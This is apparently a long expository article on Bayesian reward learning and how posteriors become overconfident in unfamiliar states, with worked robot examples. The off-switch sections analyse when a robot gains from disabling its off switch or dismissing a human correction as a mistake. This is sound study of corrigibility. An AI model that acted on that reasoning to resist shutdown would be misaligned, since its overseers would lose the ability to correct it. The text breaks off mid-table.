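# Overconfident reward predictions in unfamiliar states

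## Learning a reward, and why uncertainty about it makes a machine careful

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods that use what people do or choose to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is. The evidence rarely singles out one reward function, so many methods keep a probability distribution over the candidates. As data accumulate, the distribution narrows, and a machine that plans with it acts more confidently. When the machine reaches a state unlike any in its data, the distribution may still be narrow even though the data provide little evidence about such states. The machine then acts on a confident prediction that the data don't support.

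### States, rewards and features

Most of this work models decision-making as a Markov decision process. A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. When the machine takes an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of rewards from following it, usually with later rewards discounted.

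With enough observation, a machine can learn how the world responds to its actions. But no amount of observation reveals the reward without an assumption about how people's goals show up in their behaviour, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently state the weights of that trade-off, so they proposed learning them from an expert's driving.

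Their reward has a simple form that recurs throughout the literature:

r(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, the measured properties of the state s, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Suppose the features are "has just collided" and "is in the middle lane", each 0 or 1, with weights −0.9 and 0.1. Cruising in the middle lane then scores 0.1, and a collision there scores −0.8. The machine has to learn only the weights, and there can be far fewer weights than states. One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, more than 16,000 states, but only 64 weights, one for each block of 256 cells. Whatever the machine learns about one cell also applies to the other 255 in the block. This makes learning faster, but it also leads the machine to make confident predictions about states it has never visited.

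### Demonstrations and comparisons

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a probabilistic form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α is how much we trust the expert to choose well. The expert's choices are random and give no information about the reward when α = 0, while a single choice is strong evidence when α is high.

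Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. In a small example from Ramachandran and Amir, the expert's favoured action leads at random to one of several states, and a high reward on any one of them would explain the behaviour equally well. The uncertainty is greater when the expert's skill is also unknown, since the same behaviour could come from pursuing one goal well or another badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 result of Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not, in general, resolve this ambiguity. Some assumption about how people act therefore has to come from outside the data.

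Comparisons ask less of people. A person sees two outcomes, A and B, and says which is better. The usual way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, that rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training this kind of reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

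The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also makes this point. Comparisons therefore can't determine which outcomes have a reward above or below zero. A machine can learn from them whether to act at all only if "do nothing" was among the outcomes that people compared.

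Language models learn from human preferences largely in this way. The reward model is a trained network that scores outputs. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by a linear one, as *ToolRM* (2025) describes. Its final step is still w·φ(s), but the network has learned the features φ rather than being given them.

### Posterior, predictive uncertainty and noise

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that fits the task. If most states matter little, they suggest a distribution concentrated around zero. If there is a goal to reach, they suggest one with peaks at the low and high ends. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed demonstrations or comparisons under that function.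 Rescaling the results so that they total 1 gives the posterior.

For a linear reward, the posterior is a distribution over the weights w, but a planner needs a number for a particular state. One can draw many weight lists from the posterior, compute w·φ(s) with each, and measure how much the results vary. This spread is the predictive uncertainty of the state s, and it depends on the state's features as well as on the weights. In the driving example, the weight on collisions may be very uncertain while the reward for every state without a collision is still well known, because that weight is multiplied by zero there.

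Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data could remove it, unlike the noise in preference labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people label preferences under time pressure and may read the instructions differently, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Suppose four people compare A with B and three choose A. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the reward gap is 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.2, so even its sign is in doubt. If 3,000 out of 4,000 choose A, the estimate is still 1.1 but the standard error falls to 0.04. Almost all the epistemic uncertainty is gone, but the noise is unchanged because the next person asked still has a one in four chance of choosing B.

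Collecting more labels doesn't correct every error in a learned reward. If most annotators favour the longer answer because it looks more helpful, further labels from the same people will only make the machine more confident in the wrong reward.

### What a veto is worth

Epistemic uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people check its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard analysis. A robot has a plan worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

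A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the human, the robot's best option is worth max(μ,0), where μ is the mean of U under the robot's posterior. The gain from allowing a veto is the difference:

gain = E[max(U,0)] − max(μ,0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the posterior gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. When μ is positive, the gain equals the probability that the plan is harmful times the average harm if it is.

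Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When μ is positive, the gain is σ·n(μ/σ) − μ·N(−μ/σ), where n is the standard normal density and N is its cumulative distribution function. The table uses μ = 1, so the plan looks good on average.

| σ | Probability that the plan is harmful | Gain from a veto | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
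|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 12% |
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 | 44% |

The plan has the same expected value in every row. The robot does much better by waiting when σ = 3, but gains almost nothing by waiting when σ = 0.1. In that case, even a small drawback to asking, such as a few seconds' delay, would make going ahead the better choice.

The last column covers a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this human as allowing the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). Mistakes happen mostly when U is close to zero, and a larger β means more of them. With a normal belief and a positive μ, waiting is the better choice exactly when σ² is greater than 2μβ. The column expresses this limit as the rate at which the human would wrongly stop a plan worth 1. A robot with σ = 3 should defer even to someone who wrongly stops such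 a plan four times in ten. At σ = 0.1, almost any human error rate is too high, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

A robot that is confident about the reward is sometimes right to ignore a human's correction. The paper's example is a self-driving car carrying only a toddler, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is unfounded, and it will then treat a correction it badly needs as a human mistake.

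The result does not depend on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again find that the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. A more serious limitation is that in the original game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch first, learn what it can, and decide for itself.

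Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't work either, because it needs to be unsure in the right places. In the same paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its σ matched that of the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more as the number of available actions grew.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

A machine can have an excellent posterior over rewards and still make no use of its spread. If a planner cannot ask anyone about the reward and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior, it makes the same choices as a planner that uses only the mean reward of each state.

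Ramachandran and Amir prove this in a few lines. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, where each state's weight is how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward function. Averaging the policy's value over all reward functions in the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing its value with the average reward function.

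Suppose a robot can take a dirt path worth 1 for certain, or a track over unfamiliar ground whose worth has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 3. A planner that maximizes expected reward takes the track, and would do the same if the standard deviation were 0.01 or 300. If the robot can first ask someone who knows the ground, and takes the path when the answer is no, its expected reward rises to about 2.25, so asking is worth some trouble. The spread now matters because the robot gains max(U,0) over taking the path, where U is the track's worth minus the path's. This function has a kink at zero, so its average depends on the spread of U as well as the mean.

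When nobody is available to ask, the designer can make the machine averse to risk. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that planning for the expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. Their robot instead samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, which would keep it on the dirt path.

### Narrow posteriors on new ground

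Asking the owner and risk-averse planning both take σ as given, and both lose their effect as σ shrinks. This is appropriate in familiar states. A robot that has crossed dirt a thousand times, with its owner's approval each time, should stop asking about dirt.

"Inverse Reward Design" opens with an example in which an engineer, Alice, trains a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt and to avoid grass where it can. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot, but it meets some once deployed. Its terrain classifier returns a meaningless answer, the reward computed from that answer is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into the lava. Suppose its posterior gives the route across the lava a mean of 1 and a σ of 3. The robot then has good reason to stop and let Alice decide. If the mean is the same but σ is 0.1, it has no such reason, and if she reaches for the off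 switch, the calculation above gives it a reason not to let her use it. Alice's data are the same in both cases and contain no lava, so the difference in σ comes from how the robot represents its uncertainty about the reward.

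## How a posterior narrows without learning about new states

The posterior for a linear reward with a normal prior can be worked out by hand. The calculation shows which unfamiliar states still have uncertain rewards and how more data affects that uncertainty. The remedies in later sections differ widely, but they all build on this calculation.

### The variance formula

Suppose a person rates some states directly. Each rating y is the true reward w·φ(s) plus random noise with variance 1. Before any ratings, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

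log posterior(w) = −½ Σ(yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² − ½|w|² + constant

This is a quadratic in w, so the posterior is again normal. The more sharply the quadratic curves around its peak, the fewer weights remain plausible. Its curvature is the matrix

H = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + I

Each rating adds a term φφᵀ, which depends on the features of the rated state. The identity matrix I is the precision of the prior, where precision means the inverse of variance. If the noise variance isn't 1, one divides the sum by it. The inverse of H contains the posterior variances and covariances of the weights, and the predictive variance of a state with features φ is

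φᵀH⁻¹φ

The textbook chapter *Regression* derives this formula step by step.

The ratings do not appear in H, so the width of the posterior depends on which states the person rated, not on the ratings they gave. A surprising rating moves the centre of the posterior without widening it, unless the learner also estimates the noise from the data.

Each rating adds precision only along its own φ. In a direction at right angles to all the training features, the posterior variance equals the prior variance. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows something similar for neural networks. Its example is the MNIST images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights that multiply it have no effect on any training prediction, and their posterior equals their prior. The result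 extends to any combination of inputs that stays constant during training. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled networks from the posterior, the weights along directions in which the images hardly varied followed the prior almost exactly.

How much the posterior narrows also depends on the number of features. As *Regression* notes, n data points can cover at most n directions. A reward model with 4,096 features, fitted to 1,000 ratings, therefore has at least 3,096 directions in which the posterior is the same as the prior. In a model with two features, by contrast, 100 ratings at (1,0) and 100 at (0,1) determine both weights to within about 0.10. Those weights determine the reward of every state the two features can describe, including states nobody has visited.

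For comparisons, H adds up differences between features. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, includes this version. The features z are the numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and an answer, and

H = Σ k(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here z⁺ belongs to the preferred answer, z⁻ to the rejected one, and λ is the prior precision. The factor k is p(1 − p), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice. It equals 0.25 when the two answers have the same reward and falls to 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, so an easy comparison adds little information. If 100 people compare a state at (1,0) with one at (0,0) and the reward gap is about 1, the standard deviation of the first weight is about 0.22. With 100 direct ratings instead, it would be 0.10.

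If a feature has the same value in both halves of every pair, it cancels in the difference, so the data contain no information about its weight, however often the feature appears. For example, two answers to the same prompt share every feature that depends only on the prompt.

### Four kinds of novelty

For example, suppose a delivery robot's owner rates its trips. The first feature is speed in metres per second, and the second is 1 if the route crosses grass and 0 otherwise. In training, the robot makes 100 trips at 1 metre per second and never crosses grass, so every trip has φ = (1,0). The ratings average 1. H then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The posterior for the weight on speed is 0.99 ± 0.10, since 100/101 is 0.99 and 1/√101 is 0.10. The posterior for the weight on grass remains at its prior value, 0 ± 1.

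A trip across grass at the usual speed, (1,1), has an *unseen feature*, one that never varied in training and now takes a new value. The predicted reward is 0.99 and the variance is 1/101 + 1, so the standard deviation is 1.0, ten times that on a path. This gives the robot a reason to ask before it crosses.

A *broken correlation* occurs when features that always varied together in training no longer do. Suppose a second robot has one sensor for paving and another for street lights, and all its 100 training trips were on paved, lit streets. Every trip has φ = (1,1), and the ratings again average 1. H now has 101 on its diagonal and 100 off it. The ratings determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. Each weight is estimated at 0.50 ± 0.71, and if one is too high, the other is almost certainly too low. On a paved, lit street these errors cancel, and the prediction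 is 1.00 ± 0.10. On a paved street without lights, (1,0), the prediction is 0.50 ± 0.71. The true reward there might be 1 if the owner cares only about paving, or 0 if the owner cares only about lights, and both values are within one standard deviation of the prediction.

The video game CoinRun has such a correlation, because the coin that the player has to collect is always at the right of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how trained agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. A posterior over the weights of both features would keep both explanations, whereas ordinary training produces a single agent that follows one of them.

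Real correlations are rarely perfect, and a small number of exceptions narrows the posterior considerably. If 1 of the 100 trips was on a paved street without lights, the standard deviation for such streets falls from 0.71 to 0.58. If 100 of 10,000 trips were on such streets, it falls to 0.10, about what 100 ratings of unlit streets alone would give. The other 9,900 trips contribute almost nothing to this prediction.

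The first robot encounters a *farther value* when it travels at 5 metres per second, (5,0), well beyond its training range. The prediction is 4.95 ± 0.50. As *Regression* points out, uncertainty in a linear model grows with the size of the input. Here the uncertainty and the predicted reward are both five times as large as at the usual speed, so the uncertainty is still about a tenth of the prediction. If the owner finds a robot at that speed alarming and would rate the trip −5, the true reward is 20 standard deviations below the prediction. The robot was trained at only one speed, and the model's predictions for other speeds lie on a straight line from zero through the reward at that speed.

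The last kind of novelty is an *unrecorded difference*, which matters to people but leaves every feature value familiar. Suppose the robot makes an ordinary trip at 1 metre per second on a path, but its wheels rattle as it passes a window where a baby is asleep. Neither feature records the baby, so the trip has φ = (1,0) and the prediction is 0.99 ± 0.10 whatever the trip is worth to the owner. If it is worth −5, the prediction is 60 standard deviations too high. The variance formula depends on the state only through φ, so it cannot distinguish this trip from the hundred before it.

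The table shows what happens when the robots collect 10,000 ratings instead of 100, in the same conditions and with the same average.

| Kind of state | Features | After 100 ratings | After 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trip | (1,0) | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Unseen feature | (1,1) | 0.99 ± 1.00 | 1.00 ± 1.00 |
| Broken correlation, trained on (1,1) | (1,0) | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
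| Farther value | (5,0) | 4.95 ± 0.50 | 5.00 ± 0.05 |
| Unrecorded difference | (1,0) | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

The extra ratings don't change the uncertainty of the predictions for grass and unlit streets, which is correct because the ratings contain no information about either. At high speed and near the sleeping baby, the predictions become ten times more confident but remain wrong. The fast trip's reward of −5 is now 200 standard deviations from its predicted value, and the reward for the trip past the baby is 600 standard deviations from its predicted value.

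This changes the value of the owner's veto. If the alternative is to stay at home for a reward of 0, the formula in the previous section gives a gain of about 0.08 from asking before the trip across grass and about 0.10 from asking before the trip without lights. For the fast trip and the trip past the baby, the robot calculates a gain of almost zero, although the owner would stop both.

### Uncertainty that comes from the prior

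The standard deviation of 1.0 on grass comes almost entirely from the prior. The designer chose a variance of 1 for each weight, and the ratings gave no information about the weight on grass. If the designer had given that weight a prior standard deviation of 0.01, perhaps because most features don't matter in most tasks, the prediction for grass would have been 0.99 ± 0.10, as confident as the one for a path. Leaving a feature such as grass off the list has the same effect as setting its prior standard deviation to zero, so the designer fixes its weight at zero, usually without meaning to.

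Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide prior in these directions can make neural networks less accurate. When a corner pixel that was always black in training lights up, each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight, and the noise spreads through the later layers. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the pixel. On heavily pixelated photographs, averaging over the posterior gave 44% accuracy, against 69% for a single network with ordinary training. Linear models avoid this loss of accuracy because their average prediction over the posterior is the same as the prediction from the single most probable set of weights.

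Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in the directions where the training inputs hardly varied. This prior made their networks more accurate on most of the altered images. But in the delivery robot, the same kind of prior would remove almost all uncertainty about grass. An image classifier should ignore corner pixels because they don't help identify the handwritten digit, but whether a robot should ignore grass depends on what its owner wants, and the training data contain no evidence about that.

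The kind of novelty a state presents also depends on the feature list. If the first robot had a sensor for sleeping babies that read 0 on every training trip, the trip past the window would have an unseen feature, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Or the designer could replace the grass feature with the square of the speed. These two features were perfectly correlated in training, because every trip was at 1 metre per second, where speed and its square are both 1. A trip at 5 metres per second has features (5,25) and breaks the correlation. After 100 ratings the prediction is 14.9 ± 14.2. This is a poor estimate, but the true reward of −5 is now only 1.4 standard deviations away. A Gaussian process can have a similar effect without a hand-written list of extra features.

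### What happens with a great deal of data

The pattern in the table is an instance of a general theorem. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem concerns models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, one setting of which is the truth. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter that makes the data most probable. Its covariance approaches

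(nF)⁻¹

where F is the Fisher information, the average curvature that one observation adds. Standard deviations therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and a hundred times more data makes the posterior ten times narrower. The influence of the prior fades, as long as the prior gave some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth.

The theorem requires F to have an inverse, so the data must add curvature in every direction. For the robot that never crossed grass, F is zero along the grass weight. For the robot with two sensors, it is zero along the difference between the two weights. The theorem doesn't apply to the full list of weights in either case, and the posterior never narrows in the direction where F is zero. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) states that if the curvature is positive in every direction at the best parameter, no other parameter fits equally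 well. Its version of the theorem needs only that the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior are concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. A linear reward learned from Bradley-Terry comparisons with a normal prior satisfies both conditions.

When the model is correct and the data cover every direction, the narrow posterior deserves trust even in new places. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study learners that train on one distribution of inputs and then face another, while the rule that connects inputs to outputs stays the same. With enough data, the extra prediction error on the new distribution is at most of the order of

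Tr(F_new F_train⁻¹)/n

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a linear reward and a single new state, this expression reduces to φᵀ(Σφᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹φ, which is the predictive variance without the prior. So the formula gives the right scale for the error. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. In the delivery robot's case, if the reward really is proportional to speed, a narrow prediction at 5 metres per second is justified and a cautious robot would ask for no reason.

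The disagreement is then over how often the model is correct. Ge and colleagues argue that this assumption is becoming more realistic because large models are flexible enough to closely approximate almost any true rule. But flexibility alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's other conditions. A model with more parameters has more directions that the training data may fail to cover, and if the data miss any of them, F_train has no inverse. Even a flexible model also can't use a difference that its inputs don't record. In the sleeping baby example, the rule connecting inputs to rewards has changed, so the same φ that used to be worth 1 is now worth −5.

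### When the truth is not among the candidates

A model is misspecified when its set of candidate reward functions does not contain the true one. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior still narrows to a limited set of parameters, even though no candidate is right. That set may contain more than one point, and the posterior need not converge within it.

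The posterior concentrates on the parameters closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true process, of the log ratio between the data's probability under the truth and its probability under the candidate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) establishes the same kind of concentration for models with infinitely many parameters, so more flexibility doesn't by itself keep the posterior wide. There are exceptions, such as the simulations reviewed in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022), where the set of candidates has gaps and the posterior settles on a mixture of several candidates instead of the closest one.

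For ratings with normal noise of a known size, the closest parameter is the one with the smallest average squared error over the training states. Suppose the owner's true reward at speed x is 1.5x − 0.5x², which is 1 at 1 metre per second and −5 at 5, as in the example above, but the model allows only straight lines wx. If all the training trips are at speed 1, the posterior concentrates on w = 1. If half are at speed 1 and half at speed 2, it concentrates on w = 0.6. The robot becomes equally certain of a different w in each case, although the owner's true reward is the same.

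With 10,000 ratings split between speeds 1 and 2, the prediction at speed 5 is 3.00 ± 0.03, but the true reward is −5. Training on trips spread evenly over speeds 1 to 5 would not fix the model either. The best line would then have a weight of −0.55, which improves the prediction at speed 5 to −2.7 but gives the harmless trip at speed 1 a negative reward. In all these cases the posterior narrows at the usual rate, because the variance formula does not depend on how well the line fits.

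Reweighting the training data can partly help. If the robot will mostly travel at speed 2, counting those trips more heavily makes the best line fit better around that speed. Ge and colleagues prove that this is the best available approach for some misspecified models, but their guarantee requires a limit on how much more common any input is in the new setting than in training. If the training data contain no trips at speed 5, there are none to count more heavily.

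Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the misspecified posterior is again approximately normal and narrows as 1/√n, but its width is generally wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the closest parameter. In their example, a model assumes that observations have variance 1 when the true variance is σ². If the owner's ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the model's 95% interval for the average reward contains it only about 49% of the time. Collecting more ratings doesn't change that percentage, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate. If the true noise is smaller than the model assumes, the interval is too wide.

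The standard correction for the width is the sandwich covariance, which also uses the observed scatter in the data. Bochkina reviews several ways of building it into a posterior. In the example with noisy ratings, it would make the interval three times wider and restore 95% coverage. It would not help much with the fast trip, because the corrected width still describes uncertainty about the closest parameter and also shrinks as 1/√n. The distance between the closest line and the owner's true reward stays the same.

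### Narrow weights and accurate predictions

The data can determine the weights poorly even when the machine predicts rewards well, and vice versa. Each weight of the robot with two sensors is very uncertain, yet the robot predicts the reward of a paved, lit street to within 0.10. For the robot that has seen only one speed, the data determine the weight on speed to within 0.10, but the predicted reward for a fast trip may be off by 10.

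Small errors in the weights can also lead to large losses when a planner acts on them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, consider a robot that trades path length against jerky movement. The user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to them. On one planning task, the first estimate leads to a nearly optimal path, with a reward of −5.92 against the optimal −5.84, while the second scores −6.36. On another task, the second estimate finds the best path and the first does worse. A planner may choose the same route over a wide range of weights and then switch suddenly, so equally small errors can have very different effects.

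Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if the weights differ at all from the true ones, the loss in general has no upper limit. Good performance in one environment also does not guarantee good performance in another. In simulations of three robot tasks, they measured how well a set of weights' reward in one environment predicted its reward in another. The average correlation was 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, but only 0.48 for a simulated driver and 0.44 for a robot moving among people.

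Testing the learned reward on new comparisons may not reveal these errors if the comparisons come from the same situations as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports three benchmark tasks in which the learned reward had high test accuracy but produced poor behaviour once a policy optimized it, even with large amounts of preference data. For example, if the two-sensor robot gives all the weight to street lights, it predicts the owner's ratings perfectly on every paved, lit street, in training and in testing. But it will also take a lit route across a muddy field if that route is shorter, because its learned reward doesn't penalize mud.

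## The case for trusting the features

A designer can easily build a learner that stays uncertain about every unfamiliar state by giving each state its own weight, so that a rating of one state doesn't affect the prediction for any other. The variance formula then has one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. After 10,000 ratings of one street, the prediction for the next street is still the prior, 0 ± 1.

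This learner never makes a confident mistake about a new state because it never infers anything about one, so a delivery robot built this way would have to ask its owner about every street at every speed. An owner who has approved a hundred trips along paths expects the robot to take a new path without asking. The robot can do so only by assuming that the new path has something in common with the old ones, and the designer specifies that assumption in the feature list. If the features are right, ratings of old states are evidence about new ones, and that evidence justifies a narrow posterior.

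### An error bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give this argument an exact form. They assume that the true reward is w*·φ, where φ is a known and fixed list of d features, and that neither φ nor w* is longer than some limit (L for the features, B for the weights). People compare n pairs of outcomes and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Let x be the difference in features between the two outcomes in a pair, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all the pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

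‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ R, where R = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

C is a universal constant, and λ is a small positive number the designer chooses. In the proof, γ is the smallest value p(1 − p) can take within the limits on φ and w. The left side measures the error v = ŵ − w* as √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v) rather than by its ordinary length, so an error counts heavily in directions the comparisons covered well and hardly at all in directions they missed.

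For any two outcomes whose features differ by x, whether or not anyone compared them, it follows that the error in the predicted reward gap is at most

R·√(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x)

Apart from scaling and the factor k, the square root is the predictive standard deviation from the previous section. So if the assumption holds, the posterior's spread also bounds the real error, up to a constant, even for outcomes unlike any in the data. With λ proportional to 1/n, this bound shrinks as 1/√n in every direction the comparisons cover, but in directions they never cover it stays at a fixed multiple of B, however many comparisons people make.

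One of the paper's examples shows how much a learner can know about something it has never seen. There are four actions:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1,0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1,0,0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| D | (0,1,0) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. Nobody compares D, the best action, with anything. A differs from B only in the second feature, and so does D from C, so every comparison of A with B also helps estimate the gap between D and C. After 10,000 of them, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.02. A learner with a separate weight for each action could not estimate D's reward from these comparisons.

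The same example shows where confidence would be a mistake. The weight on the first feature depends on the single comparison of B with C, and 27% of the time the person picks B, the worse of the two. When that happens, a learner that acts on its best estimate may choose A or B, whose rewards are at least 1 lower than D's. Zhu and colleagues prove that this learner's average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. If the learner instead ranks actions by the low end of each action's confidence range, its loss shrinks towards zero as n grows.

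The bound has no term for a wrong feature list, so it gives no guarantee if the owner's reward for speed is a curve and the model allows only straight lines. Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound for rewards not linear in their parameters, as in a neural network. This second bound has an extra term that depends on how fast the reward's gradient changes with the parameters. More data doesn't reduce this term, and they leave open how to remove it.

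### Learning where nobody gives a reward

In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent doesn't always see its reward. A second process, the monitor, determines at each step whether the agent receives the true reward or a blank. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the environment produces a reward either way, so there is a right way to behave even when the agent can't see the reward. The agent's goal is to maximize all its rewards, including the hidden ones.

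Earlier work on these problems used tables with a separate entry for each state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses neural networks instead. Its agent waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 cells. The agent earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step there is a 5% chance that one plant becomes drier. A table would need entries for more than 10²¹ states. One network learns to predict rewards from those the agent observes, and another uses the predictions to learn which actions bring more reward in the long run.

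In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's first experiment, the agent can take a penalty of 0.2 to see its reward for a step. The best policy is to do this while learning and then stop, and the agent with a reward network did almost exactly that. They also trained an agent that treats every unseen reward as 0. It kept taking the penalty throughout, because it counted watering a plant as worth 0 unless it saw the reward.

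The second experiment hides all rewards in the right half of the room. No table-based learner can solve this task, because its data would be the same whether the owner wanted the plants on the right watered or left dry, and the best policy differs between the two cases. The reward network, trained only on the left half, led the agent to water the plants properly on both sides. Its average squared error in the right half was 1.004 times its error in the left, with a margin of 0.013.

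This is strong evidence that a network can generalize usefully where a table would fail, but the network has not learned what the owner wants on the right side of the room. The agent's view is centred on itself, so a plant looks much the same on either side, and the experimenters set the same reward for watering it on both. If they had made watering harmful on the right, the training data would have been the same, and the agent would have watered those plants just as confidently.

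### Cacti and unfamiliar plants

In the third experiment, the hidden half of the room also contains four cacti, and watering one lowers the reward by 1. The input encodes an ordinary plant as (1,1,0) and a cactus as (0,1,1). The agent never sees a reward for watering a cactus. It waters cacti about as often as it waters ordinary plants, although their codes differ.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization and measure it with a ratio:

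mean squared error where rewards are hidden / mean squared error where the agent observes them

A ratio near 1, as in the half-hidden room, means the network predicts hidden rewards as well as observed ones. A much larger ratio means it extrapolates badly. With cacti the ratio was 2.05 × 10⁹, but its margin of error over ten runs was 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times the ratio. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the error on observed rewards, approaches zero as the network fits those rewards. Suppose the network predicts 1 for watering a cactus when the true reward is −1, a squared error of 4. If further training reduces the error on observed rewards from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the ratio for cacti rises from 40,000 to 400 million, even though the prediction for cacti hasn't changed. The agent also can't compute the ratio, because that requires knowing the hidden rewards.

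The cactus is less of a problem for trusting the features than it first appears. Suppose a linear model uses the three digits as features, keeps the prior and noise from the previous section, and is trained on 100 ratings of ordinary plants that average 1. A cactus breaks the correlation between the first two digits, and its third digit marks a feature absent from the training data. The model would predict a reward of 0.50 ± 1.23 for watering it, so the true reward of −1 would be well within the plausible range. The features record the difference between a plant and a cactus, but a single trained network gives one prediction without a range of uncertainty.

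The last experiment adds a remedy. Plants and cacti now grow in both halves, and the hidden half also has unfamiliar plants with other codes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly draw ten networks, average the k lowest predictions and train the agent on the result. This adapts an earlier method called "learning to be cautious". A smaller k makes the agent more cautious, and k = 10 averages all ten predictions.

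| Waterings per episode | One network | k = 10 | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
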